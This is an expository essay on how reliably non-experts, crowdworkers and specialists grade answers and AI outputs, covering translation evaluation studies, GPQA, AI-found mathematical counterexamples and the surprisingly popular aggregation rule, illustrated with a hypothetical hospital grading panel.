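*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a grader's error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the grader's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Only the noise changes when the same grader marks the same item again, so a second look mainly catches slips.

The hospital should have students re-mark answers they marked correctly as well as those they marked incorrectly. If students choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and don't remember their first marks, one who knows the material but slips 10% of the time will correct 90% of their wrong marks and spoil 10% of their right ones. A student who guesses will correct half of their wrong marks and spoil half of their right ones. A student with a firm misconception will correct none. If the hospital returned only the wrong marks, the guesser would seem careless, and students would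 soon realise that every returned mark was wrong.

Students who remember their first marks may repeat them out of habit, so it helps to wait a few weeks and mix the old answers with new ones. Students may also repeat a careless mistake because they take the same shortcut both times.

The second round should show students the same information as the first. In *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, five workers relabelled posts after seeing part of the conversation around them, and five new workers labelled posts with this context too. The added context made the labels more accurate. The original mistakes were partly due to missing information, which neither care nor expertise would have supplied. The hospital's students might also misjudge an answer because they can't see the patient's earlier messages.

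A useful variation is to give graders the missing knowledge between the two rounds. *SciPredict* (2026) had scientists predict the results of experiments, then answer the same questions again after reading relevant background material. The hospital could give half of its students a page on drug interactions before the second round. If those students improve much more than the rest, many of their mistakes came from a lack of knowledge.

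### Where the wrong answers fall

When "safe" and "unsafe" are the only options, everyone who is wrong about an answer gives it the same mark. To see whether wrong marks scatter, the hospital would have to ask a more specific question, such as whether an answer's main problem is its dose, a drug interaction, a missing warning or nothing at all. If six of the eighteen students are wrong about an answer and are equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, all six will choose the same one by chance only once in 243 times, so a cluster like that almost certainly has a common cause.

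AI models can all disagree with an answer key for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) discusses science questions on which seven runs of AI models all chose the same option and the answer key gave another. It warns that the models may share a gap in their knowledge, have misread the question in the same way, or be right. A manual check of three suspicious questions found good evidence of a wrong key for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

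Unclear instructions can also make careful, knowledgeable graders choose the same wrong option. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared opinion labels from experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model, and attributed systematic misinterpretations to ambiguous guidelines. The hospital could ask a few students to explain their choice before concluding that they need more training.

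Scattered answers don't rule out missing knowledge either, because people who know nothing about a question may guess at random. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 hard science questions for unusual answer patterns. The weaker AI models seemed to answer these almost at random, while the stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. First-year students' answers might scatter in the same way on a question that misleads most final-year students. A second look can help here, since students who guess will often change their answers.

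### Explaining the error

If a student has overlooked a decimal point, someone only has to point it out. If the student doesn't know why two drugs are dangerous together, a short explanation may be enough. If it is, the hospital can add the rule to the students' checklist. A student who can't follow the explanation probably needs more training than a checklist can provide.

The risk is that students will accept any explanation from someone who seems to know better. Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that reading arguments for both sides can help guard against this. They recruited 192 people online to answer questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge, with help from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy on the questions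 where the model was wrong.

The hospital could therefore give students an equally long and confident explanation for each verdict, without revealing which one the specialists support. Students who recognise the right explanation probably know enough to judge the answer, while those who choose at random do not. Recchia and colleagues presented the arguments before people settled on an answer, so their result only indirectly supports correcting mistakes this way.

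### Paid graders who missed obvious errors

Graders can miss errors that take no special knowledge to see. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) had 124 paid crowdworkers mark errors in short AI-written hotel highlights by comparing them with longer descriptions. All the workers were native English speakers from Britain or the United States, and other clients had approved more than 90% of their earlier work. The researchers ran three pilots to improve the task and offered a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River.

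Only 24% of the workers passed. Experts at the travel company trivago checked 60 errors marked by workers and found that 32 were not errors. These false marks were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a piece of information in the description marked it as an error. Adding workers who take this shortcut would not remove the false marks.

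Graders who are paid little can still be expensive if many of them are careless. Everyone earned £8 an hour, and those who passed earned another £4.60. If the researchers had kept only the work of those who passed, each hour of it would have cost about £38. A hospital with the same pass rate would have to recruit about 38 people to get nine attentive ones.

Screening workers does not guarantee accurate marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used only crowdworkers who had done well on a qualification task. The workers marked errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports by comparing them with the data behind them. When the researchers checked 108 of these marks, they judged only 49 fully correct. Another 17 were in the wrong category, which clearer definitions might have prevented.

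In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested whether people who claim relevant expertise grade more accurately. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to several people, one specific person or an unspecified person, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann recruited native English-speaking crowdworkers, some of whom listed "English language" among their skills, and seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes.

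| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed English-language expertise | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students | 7 | 80.8% |

Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in "English language" scored about the same as those who didn't, perhaps because many did not take the term to mean linguistics. The students did better than the crowdworkers even though English was their second language, but there were only seven students, so the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Low pay probably doesn't explain the crowdworkers' scores, since £15 an hour is very high for the platform. The study can't separate effort from knowledge, because the students knew more linguistics and may also have been more careful.

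Pooling answers removed many of the errors. The most common answer among the students and self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for the average member of that group. Some of the remaining disagreement came from the instructions, which classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many participants treated them as unspecified individuals instead, an "error" that more effort would not have prevented, and Hartmann later revised the categories.

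The students were also cheaper once Hartmann discarded the weaker crowdworkers. The self-described experts cost $41 per 100 marks, but Hartmann kept the marks of only 18 of the 41 workers. This raised the cost to $93 per 100 marks kept, compared with $69 for the students.

### GPQA and missing knowledge

The clearest evidence of knowledge-limited errors comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that David Rein and other researchers released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. Each has four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results:

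| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Highly skilled non-experts | 34% |
| Experts with a PhD in the field or studying for one | 65% |

The non-experts were paid, had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question, so haste probably doesn't explain their low scores. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, 34% accuracy means they knew about 12% of the answers. By the same calculation, the experts knew about 53%.

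The experts made slips too. According to labindex, an online catalogue of AI benchmarks, their accuracy rises to 74% without the clear mistakes they later recognised. A second look or a short explanation could therefore have revealed at least a quarter of their errors.

A plurality vote of non-experts fails when one wrong option is more popular than the right answer, and the question writers designed the wrong options to tempt people from outside the field. If the non-experts' wrong choices had instead been spread evenly over the three wrong options on every question, a vote of about 30 non-experts would have matched one expert.

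AI models have since overtaken the experts. Most tests of models use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and non-experts tended to get wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when GPQA came out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, while labindex gives 81.3% for human experts on the same subset. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*).

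If researchers repeated the 2023 experiment and let non-experts consult a current model, most could copy the right answer. Their scores would rise, but they still couldn't tell when the model was wrong.

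## AI outputs whose errors only specialists see

Non-experts may miss an AI model's mistakes for the same reason they did badly on GPQA. The best evidence that they do comes from machine translation, where researchers have had crowdworkers and professional translators grade the same outputs.

### Crowdworkers and professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems and includes human translations for comparison. In 2020, its organisers had 115 crowdworkers score translations of Chinese news into English. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators grade ten translations, eight by machines and two by humans, of the same 2,000 segments of text.

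Six professionals highlighted the errors in each segment, up to a maximum of five, and recorded each error's type and severity. The types included mistranslation, omission and grammar. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a lower score is better. Three of the six marked each segment. Another six professionals and a group of 70 crowdworkers gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect. The table shows both human translations and three of the eight machine translations:

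| Translation | Rank in WMT's crowd evaluation | Crowd score (0–6) | Professional score (0–6) | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not scored | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations above every machine translation. WMT's crowdworkers put one of the human translations, Human B, last of the nine translations they scored. The crowdworkers who used the 0–6 scale put a machine translation first and Human B seventh of ten.

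Careless or inconsistent scoring probably can't explain this, because random errors largely cancel over 2,000 segments. The professionals scored Human B 0.26 points above VolcTrans, the best machine, while the crowd scored it 0.01 points below. If a crowdworker's score were typically off by one point, the difference between two translations' averages would typically be off by only 0.03 points. Errors within a news story may be related, but even if all of a translation's scores for the same story were off by the same amount, the typical error over the 155 stories would be 0.11 points.

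The crowd's average scores were also unusually close together. All ten translations averaged between 4.83 and 5.11, a range of 0.28 points, compared with 0.45 for the professionals. The difference was greater for ten English-to-German translations, where the crowd's averages covered 0.46 points and the professionals' covered 1.84. The crowd's averages would be closer together if crowdworkers missed many of the errors that separated good translations from bad ones, but random scoring errors would not have this effect.

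Inattention could have the same effect. If half of the crowdworkers picked scores without reading, the differences between translations would shrink by half. But scores picked that way would not favor any particular translation, and the crowd may have done so. One of the German translations was a paraphrase that linguists had reworded as much as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. The crowd's margins were at most 0.07 points, so this is weaker evidence than the narrow range of scores.

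The types of error in the Chinese-to-English translations suggest that the crowd missed mistakes in accuracy. Machine translations lost an average of 0.59 points for fluency problems, such as grammar and spelling, and human translations lost 0.54. For accuracy errors, machine translations lost 3.75 points and human translations lost 2.44. The machine translations therefore read almost as well as the human ones, but their meaning more often differed from the Chinese.

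### Other explanations for the gap

WMT's original ranking is weak evidence about what crowdworkers know, because its crowdworkers compared the translations with a separate human translation instead of the Chinese text. A correct translation with different wording could therefore lose points. The crowdworkers also gave fewer than one usable score per segment on average and did not score the same stories for every system.

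The 0–6 comparison is fairer because both groups saw the Chinese text and used the same scale. Each segment still got three professional scores and only one crowd score, but extra scores mainly reduce random error. The professionals may also have worked more carefully, so the study can't show how much of their advantage came from knowledge.

The professionals' judgments were also the reference standard, and professional translators may just like the way other translators write. Automatic scoring programs provide a partial check. Almost all the programs Freitag and colleagues tested produced rankings of the translations that were closer to the professionals' rankings than those of WMT's human graders were.

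Professionals were much better at ranking whole systems than at judging single segments. On individual segments, the rank correlation between the two professional groups was only about 0.5. One professional gave the Chinese-to-English translations 29% fewer error points than average, and another gave 26% more. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking these systems reliably would take 3,720 professional ratings per system. The hospital needs a verdict on each answer, so it can't rely on averaging to remove a single specialist's mistakes.

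### A claim of human parity

Inexpert graders can make a machine seem as good as a person. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Under one of their definitions, parity meant that the scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly. The graders were bilingual crowdworkers. Graders who can't tell good translations from bad ones make this test easier to pass.

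Toral, Castilho and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) with two professional translators and three language technology researchers who spoke both languages but had no translation qualifications. For each sentence, these five graders ranked a human translation, one from Microsoft and one from Google, and they could see the sentences before and after it. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

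| Graders | Human translation | Microsoft | Gap | Agreement between graders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.254 |
| Bilingual researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.130 |

The professionals had a statistically significant preference for the human translation, but the researchers did not. The researchers had made more comparisons (2,088 against 1,785), so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. But there were only five graders. One professional was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, who might be less likely to notice awkward English.

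Microsoft's claim had another problem besides inexpert grading. Half of the Chinese sentences in its test were translations from English, and such sentences tend to be simpler. Toral and colleagues found that, on those sentences alone, the five graders together had no significant preference between Microsoft's translation and the human one. The table above includes only sentences that were originally Chinese.

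### Why better outputs are harder to grade

When developers improve an AI model, errors that anyone can see may disappear faster than errors that take specialist knowledge to see. Developers and users notice garbled sentences and contradictions themselves, and can report them or train the model to avoid them. If nobody who tests the model recognises an outdated drug dose, the developers have no reason to correct it.

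An invented example shows how this affects a panel. Suppose the hospital tests an older and a newer model on 100 questions each, and no answer contains more than one error. A student notices 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, while a specialist notices 95% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones. Each student misses errors independently of the others, and no grader objects to a correct answer.

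| Model | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | One student finds | Majority of nine students finds | One specialist finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 10 | 37 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Newer | 4 | 8 | 4.4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10.2 of 12 |

The nine students find 80% of the older model's errors but only 33% of the newer one's, although they know as much as before. On the newer model they do slightly worse than a single student, because the majority outvotes the few who notice a subtle error. Their overall accuracy still rises from 90% to 92%, since the newer model makes fewer errors for them to miss. The hospital should therefore track the share of unsafe answers that its graders catch, and retest them whenever it changes models.

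Non-specialists are more likely to miss errors in fluent writing if they treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. Toral and colleagues cite an earlier translation project involving 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

The same may be true of law, finance and medicine, but *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did not test this. It compared AI models with experts on labelling tasks in these fields and left out crowdworkers because they might not be able to do the tasks satisfactorily. The skin biopsies that Piepkorn and colleagues studied do provide a direct comparison in medicine, where three general pathologists did worse than one specialist.

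### How translation researchers choose graders now

Professional translators no longer consistently prefer human translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professionals compared English-to-Japanese translations and scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above the human translator. These results make it less likely that the professionals in 2020 preferred human translations simply out of loyalty to their trade.

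WMT now chooses its graders by a mixture of credentials and past performance. In 2025, professional translators or linguists graded translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Estonian and Icelandic. Linguists, researchers and students graded those from or into Czech. For six other languages, including Russian and Arabic, the data-labelling company Toloka supplied what WMT calls an "expert crowd" of bilingual native speakers who had performed well on Toloka's platform. Most segments had two graders, although using one would be cheaper.

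Other researchers test applicants directly. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an expert group of professional translators who had to correct a translation, check facts in the source text and pass an interview. A degree in linguistics or translation was preferred but not required. Professional graders may be unavailable for rare language pairs, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used linguists in such cases.

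In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of graders can matter. They had two new groups mark errors in eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. One group was 13 professional translators, and the other was native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a degree or translation experience.

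| Graders | Errors marked per segment | Median time per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's 2024 graders | 0.65 | 34 seconds |
| Native speakers | 3.34 | 2.5 minutes |
| Professional translators | 4.66 | 6.3 minutes |

WMT's graders caught only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. Much of this gap may be due to effort, since the native speakers used nearly the same method as WMT's graders but spent about four times as long and marked five times as many errors. The professionals had a more detailed method and more time, so their lead over the native speakers can't be credited to training alone.

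More marks don't necessarily mean better grading, because nobody had an independent list of the real errors. The native speakers marked 52% of the errors the professionals had marked, and the professionals marked 65% of those the native speakers had marked. Each group may have missed real errors or marked acceptable phrases as wrong. Most of the researchers worked for Yandex, which had a system in the ranking.

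The professionals earned twice as much per hour as the native speakers and took about two and a half times as long, so they cost roughly five times as much per segment. They marked 40% more errors. Popov and colleagues did not test whether five native speakers together would have found as many.

Zouhar and colleagues found that professionals graded faster and disagreed less when they saw three translations side by side instead of one at a time. The time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average disagreement between graders fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. WMT (2026) planned to adopt side-by-side grading that year, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports 383 graders in the resulting evaluation.

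A hospital could show students several AI answers to the same question. If two answers give different doses, a student who doesn't know the right one still learns that the dose needs checking. The comparison won't help if all the answers contain the same mistake.

### Two mathematical results

Difficult work does not always require expert graders. Two famous AI-written mathematical results from 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, but one was far easier to check than the other.

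In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that, for n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model proved that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The problem is about points on a plane, but the proof constructs them from an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. To check it, a reader has to know why such a sequence exists and why one measure of the systems' complexity stays bounded as they grow, so someone who knows only geometry could understand the problem but be unable to judge the proof.

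Non-experts couldn't test the result by drawing points and counting pairs either. In one explicit example from Alon and colleagues, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With ε that small, their formula guarantees more pairs than points only once the number of points reaches about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

The specialists approved the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, also simplified the argument by realising that the construction could use a single prime number where the model had used many. A majority vote would be a poor way to judge a proof, because one person who finds a real gap is right even if the other eight have missed it.

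Software can take over much of this checking. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This version relies on two earlier theorems, whose statements the researchers compared with the original publications by hand. People also have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always reverse the original. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude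 Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes the announcement as a very casual post on X.

The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, xy is −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, and the other two give 0. Since two different inputs have the same output, no function can reverse the process. The determinant must also be constant, and a short calculation shows that it is always −2.

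In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification", though a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the formulas. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Undergraduates who know some calculus could check it by hand. Most of their mistakes would be arithmetic slips, so pooling their answers would work well.

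Specialists may still be needed to judge whether a correct result is new, because checking the mathematics does not show whether someone has already published it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Live in the Future (2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had only found existing solutions.

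The hospital could make some of its AI answers easier to check by requiring the model to quote the clinical guideline behind each recommendation. A student could then look up the passage and see whether it supports the advice, without knowing the right treatment. But a student can't look up a warning the model left out, and may not realise that the guideline doesn't apply to a particular patient. The hospital would still need specialists to look for those errors.

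## Recovering a correct minority answer

If only two of nine students recognise an outdated dose, a majority vote discards what they know. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to recover a correct minority answer without knowing which graders are best. Its *surprisingly popular rule* picks the answer that gets more votes than the graders predicted.

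### How the rule works

The hospital would ask each student whether an AI answer is safe or unsafe, and what percentage of the students will mark it safe. It would then average the forecasts. If the percentage of students who marked the answer safe is lower than the average forecast, the verdict would be "unsafe", even if most students marked it safe.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, perhaps because all they knew was that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state. In the paper's idealised version of the question, two-thirds of people vote yes:

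| | Share of voters | Forecast for "yes" | Forecast for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 66.7% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| People who vote no | 33.3% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Average forecast | – | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Actual vote | – | 66.7% | 33.3% |

"No" loses the vote two to one, but it gets 33.3% when people expected it to get only 19.0%, so the rule correctly chooses it. Real answers can follow the same pattern. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, plotted the original data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. 68% of people said yes, but the average forecast was that 89% would, so the rule correctly chose "no".

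### Why it should work

People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania often know that others will guess Philadelphia, so they expect to be in the minority. People who believe it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. Both groups therefore forecast many "yes" votes on whether Philadelphia is the capital, and the average forecast is higher than the actual share of "yes" votes.

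The proof for two answers compares the real world with an imaginary one in which Philadelphia is the capital. In the example, 95.2% of people would vote yes in the imaginary world and 66.7% do in the real one. Voters know both percentages but not which world they live in, so each voter's forecast of the yes vote is a weighted average of the two. Someone who votes yes thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and forecasts 2/3 × 95.2% + 1/3 × 66.7%, or 85.7%. Someone who votes no puts the chance at one in six and forecasts 71.4%. Every forecast gives some weight to the higher percentage, so the average forecast is above the actual 66.7%.

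The same argument works for any question with two answers, because an answer gets a larger share of the vote in a world where it is true than in one where it is false. The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are so many voters that chance does not affect their shares of the vote.
- Voters have the same background knowledge, and their private information is independent once the truth is fixed.
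- They know how people would vote if either answer were true, and they combine this with their private information correctly.
- Everyone votes for the answer they think more likely, and some people vote for the wrong one.

Real graders will not meet all of these conditions, but some departures do little harm. If people forecast the vote only for the world they think more likely, the average forecast for Philadelphia is 85.7%, and the rule still chooses "no". If they have no idea how others will vote and all forecast 50%, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

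Votes and confidence alone are not enough to find the right answer, even with ideal voters. Prelec and colleagues show this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model, two-thirds of people again vote yes. For both cities, those who vote yes are 67% confident and those who vote no are 83% confident. Only the forecasts differ, with voters expecting "yes" to get an average of 42% for Columbia because they start out thinking it less likely to be a capital. The right answers are opposite, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right.

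With three or more options, several can beat their forecasts at once. Prelec and colleagues therefore multiply each option's share of the vote by a sum of ratios:

score of option k = share voting for k × Σ (forecast for i by k's voters / forecast for k by i's voters), for every option i, including k

For Philadelphia, "yes" scores 0.667 × (1 + 14.3/71.4) = 0.8, and "no" scores 0.333 × (1 + 71.4/14.3) = 2.0. The option with the highest score wins. This version also assumes that people who vote for an option think it more likely than other voters do.

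### The rule with nine students

The proof assumes an infinite crowd, but the rule could still help a panel of nine. Suppose some of the hospital's answers contain a hidden danger and others look just like them but are safe. Suppose also that each student has a 1-in-3 chance of marking a dangerous answer "unsafe" and a 1-in-21 chance of marking a safe one "unsafe", and that the students forecast each other's marks as accurately as the ideal voters did for Philadelphia.

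Two "unsafe" marks out of nine are then enough to beat the forecast. The rule catches 86% of the dangerous answers, while a majority vote catches 14%. But it also rejects 6.5% of the safe answers, which a majority vote would almost never reject. Worse forecasts would reduce the benefit. If the students expect 25% of marks to be "unsafe", it takes three such marks to beat the forecast, and the rule catches only 62% of the dangerous answers.

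Rejecting every answer with at least two "unsafe" marks would have given the same verdicts in the first case. The forecasts are useful when answers vary, because they indicate how many objections would be unusual for each answer.

### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

| Questions | Who answered | Result compared with majority vote |
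|---|---|---|
| Whether each state's largest city is its capital (50 states) | 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 other people from MIT | 48% fewer errors |
| 80 true-or-false general knowledge questions | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 14% fewer errors |
| Whether skin lesions were benign or malignant (80 images) | 25 dermatologists | Higher kappa |
| Whether 90 artworks were worth more than $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students | Higher kappa in both groups |

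The dermatologists are the case most like the hospital's specialists. They averaged 10.5 years of experience. Each judged 60 images and estimated how other dermatologists' opinions would divide. Biopsies provided the reference standard.

The art study shows how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared error. Expensive works are rare, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess that it is cheap. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from half to about a quarter.

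The rule helped less with general knowledge questions because people's forecasts were less informative. The average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The closer a forecast is to 50%, the less often the rule can overturn the majority.

These error reductions are probably larger than the hospital should expect, because several of the tests contained many questions that mislead most people. For example, a state's largest city is a tempting wrong answer when it isn't the capital. For the general knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority in earlier trials had been wrong about half the time. When majorities are usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

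Even with ideal voters, an experiment would need many questions to show the rule's advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. With 30 voters and 50 questions, the size of the hospital's test, the rule did significantly better than the majority in only about 40% of simulated experiments.

### Predictions of future events

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on all 256 regular-season NFL games in 2017–18. Each week they asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to pick the winners and predict how many others would agree. They used only the answers of people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", an average of 18 a week.

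*Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the rule's score from 174 correct games to 170 after another researcher found a coding error. The most common prediction scored 172.5, counting ties as half. The rule therefore did slightly worse than a simple vote of the same people, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

In one game, only 22% of participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average forecast of that share was 20%, so the rule chose the Browns. The Steelers won. There were about 18 voters, so one person switching to the Steelers would have moved the vote by more than the two-point gap and reversed the rule's choice.

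In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues tested the rule in preregistered studies of football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when they applied it to people who had shown expertise on an objective measure. A small gain is plausible for such questions, because nobody knows the winner of a future game the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

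### Choosing the most confident answer

A simpler way to let a minority answer win is to ask graders how sure they are and adopt the most confident grader's answer. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this by pairing people who had answered separately. He first adjusted their confidence ratings so that people who were always very sure would not dominate.

| Task | Better member of each pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
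|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which of two displays contained an odd item | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Comparing lines or shapes, when most people were right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Comparing lines or shapes, when most people were wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Taking the more confident answer from each pair was more accurate than relying on the better member when most people were right. When most people were wrong, it was less accurate than relying on either member, and the less confident answer was the best choice. Koriat's explanation is that people draw on similar impressions and facts, and feel confident when most of these support the same answer. People are therefore more confident in popular answers, which are usually but not always correct. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who correctly chooses Canberra.

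The danger for the hospital is a fluent answer with a hidden mistake. Most students may confidently approve it, while the one who half-remembers a problem with the dose is unsure. The hospital would then be more likely to err if it adopted the most confident mark. In a British Psychological Society article about Koriat's results, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cues reveal in advance which questions mislead a crowd. Without such cues, the hospital could not know when to trust the less confident students.

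Doctors' confidence doesn't consistently predict their accuracy either. Blanchard and colleagues found that more confident general practitioners were more accurate on written cases, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy when actors played the patients.

Confidence can still help when the hospital has only one grader for an answer. In *Improving Medical Image Decision Making by Leveraging Metacognitive Processes and Representational Similarity*, Hasan, Trueblood and colleagues (2021) had pathologists and laboratory professionals judge each of 60 difficult blood cell images twice. Keeping the more confident of each person's two judgments of an image raised accuracy from 71.6% to 73.8%. Undergraduates, who judged a larger set of images, gained about one percentage point.

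### Using forecasts to adjust scores

The surprisingly popular rule produces a verdict, but the hospital may want the probability that an answer is unsafe. Each student can then give a probability and forecast the others' average. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) compared two ways to combine these numbers.

Palley and Soll's *minimal pivoting* moves the average away from what the graders expected:

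adjusted probability = average probability + (average probability − average forecast)

Martinie and colleagues instead weight each grader by the gap between their own probability estimate and their forecast of other graders' estimates. A large gap suggests that a grader has information they think others lack.

Suppose two students put the chance that an answer about a drug is unsafe at 20% and expect the others to average 22%. A third has just studied the drug, puts the chance at 90% and expects the others to average 30%. The simple average is 43%. Minimal pivoting raises it to 62%. Weighting each student by the gap between their own estimate and the average they expect from the others gives the third student a weight of 60 and the other two a weight of 2 each, which raises the average to 86%.

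Martinie and colleagues tested both methods on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, with answers from 459 Mechanical Turk workers. After a standard correction that moved its probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, weighting by the gaps scored 6.6 points higher than the simple average on a 100-point accuracy scale. It scored 4.2 points higher than minimal pivoting, or 3.4 points higher when both were corrected. It had no such advantage on the easiest statements, where most people knew the answer.

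Its weakness is that it also gives a large weight to a grader who is wrong but believes they have special knowledge. If the third student had misread the drug's name, the panel would still put the chance of danger at 86%. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) develops a related version of the surprisingly popular rule that uses probabilities instead of votes, so that better-informed people have more influence.

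Forecasts might also help the hospital choose graders. Schroeder (2025) describes a theoretical link between how accurately people answer and how accurately they predict others' answers. A student who forecasts classmates' marks well may therefore deserve more trust, even on answers with no reference standard.

### Pooling AI models' answers

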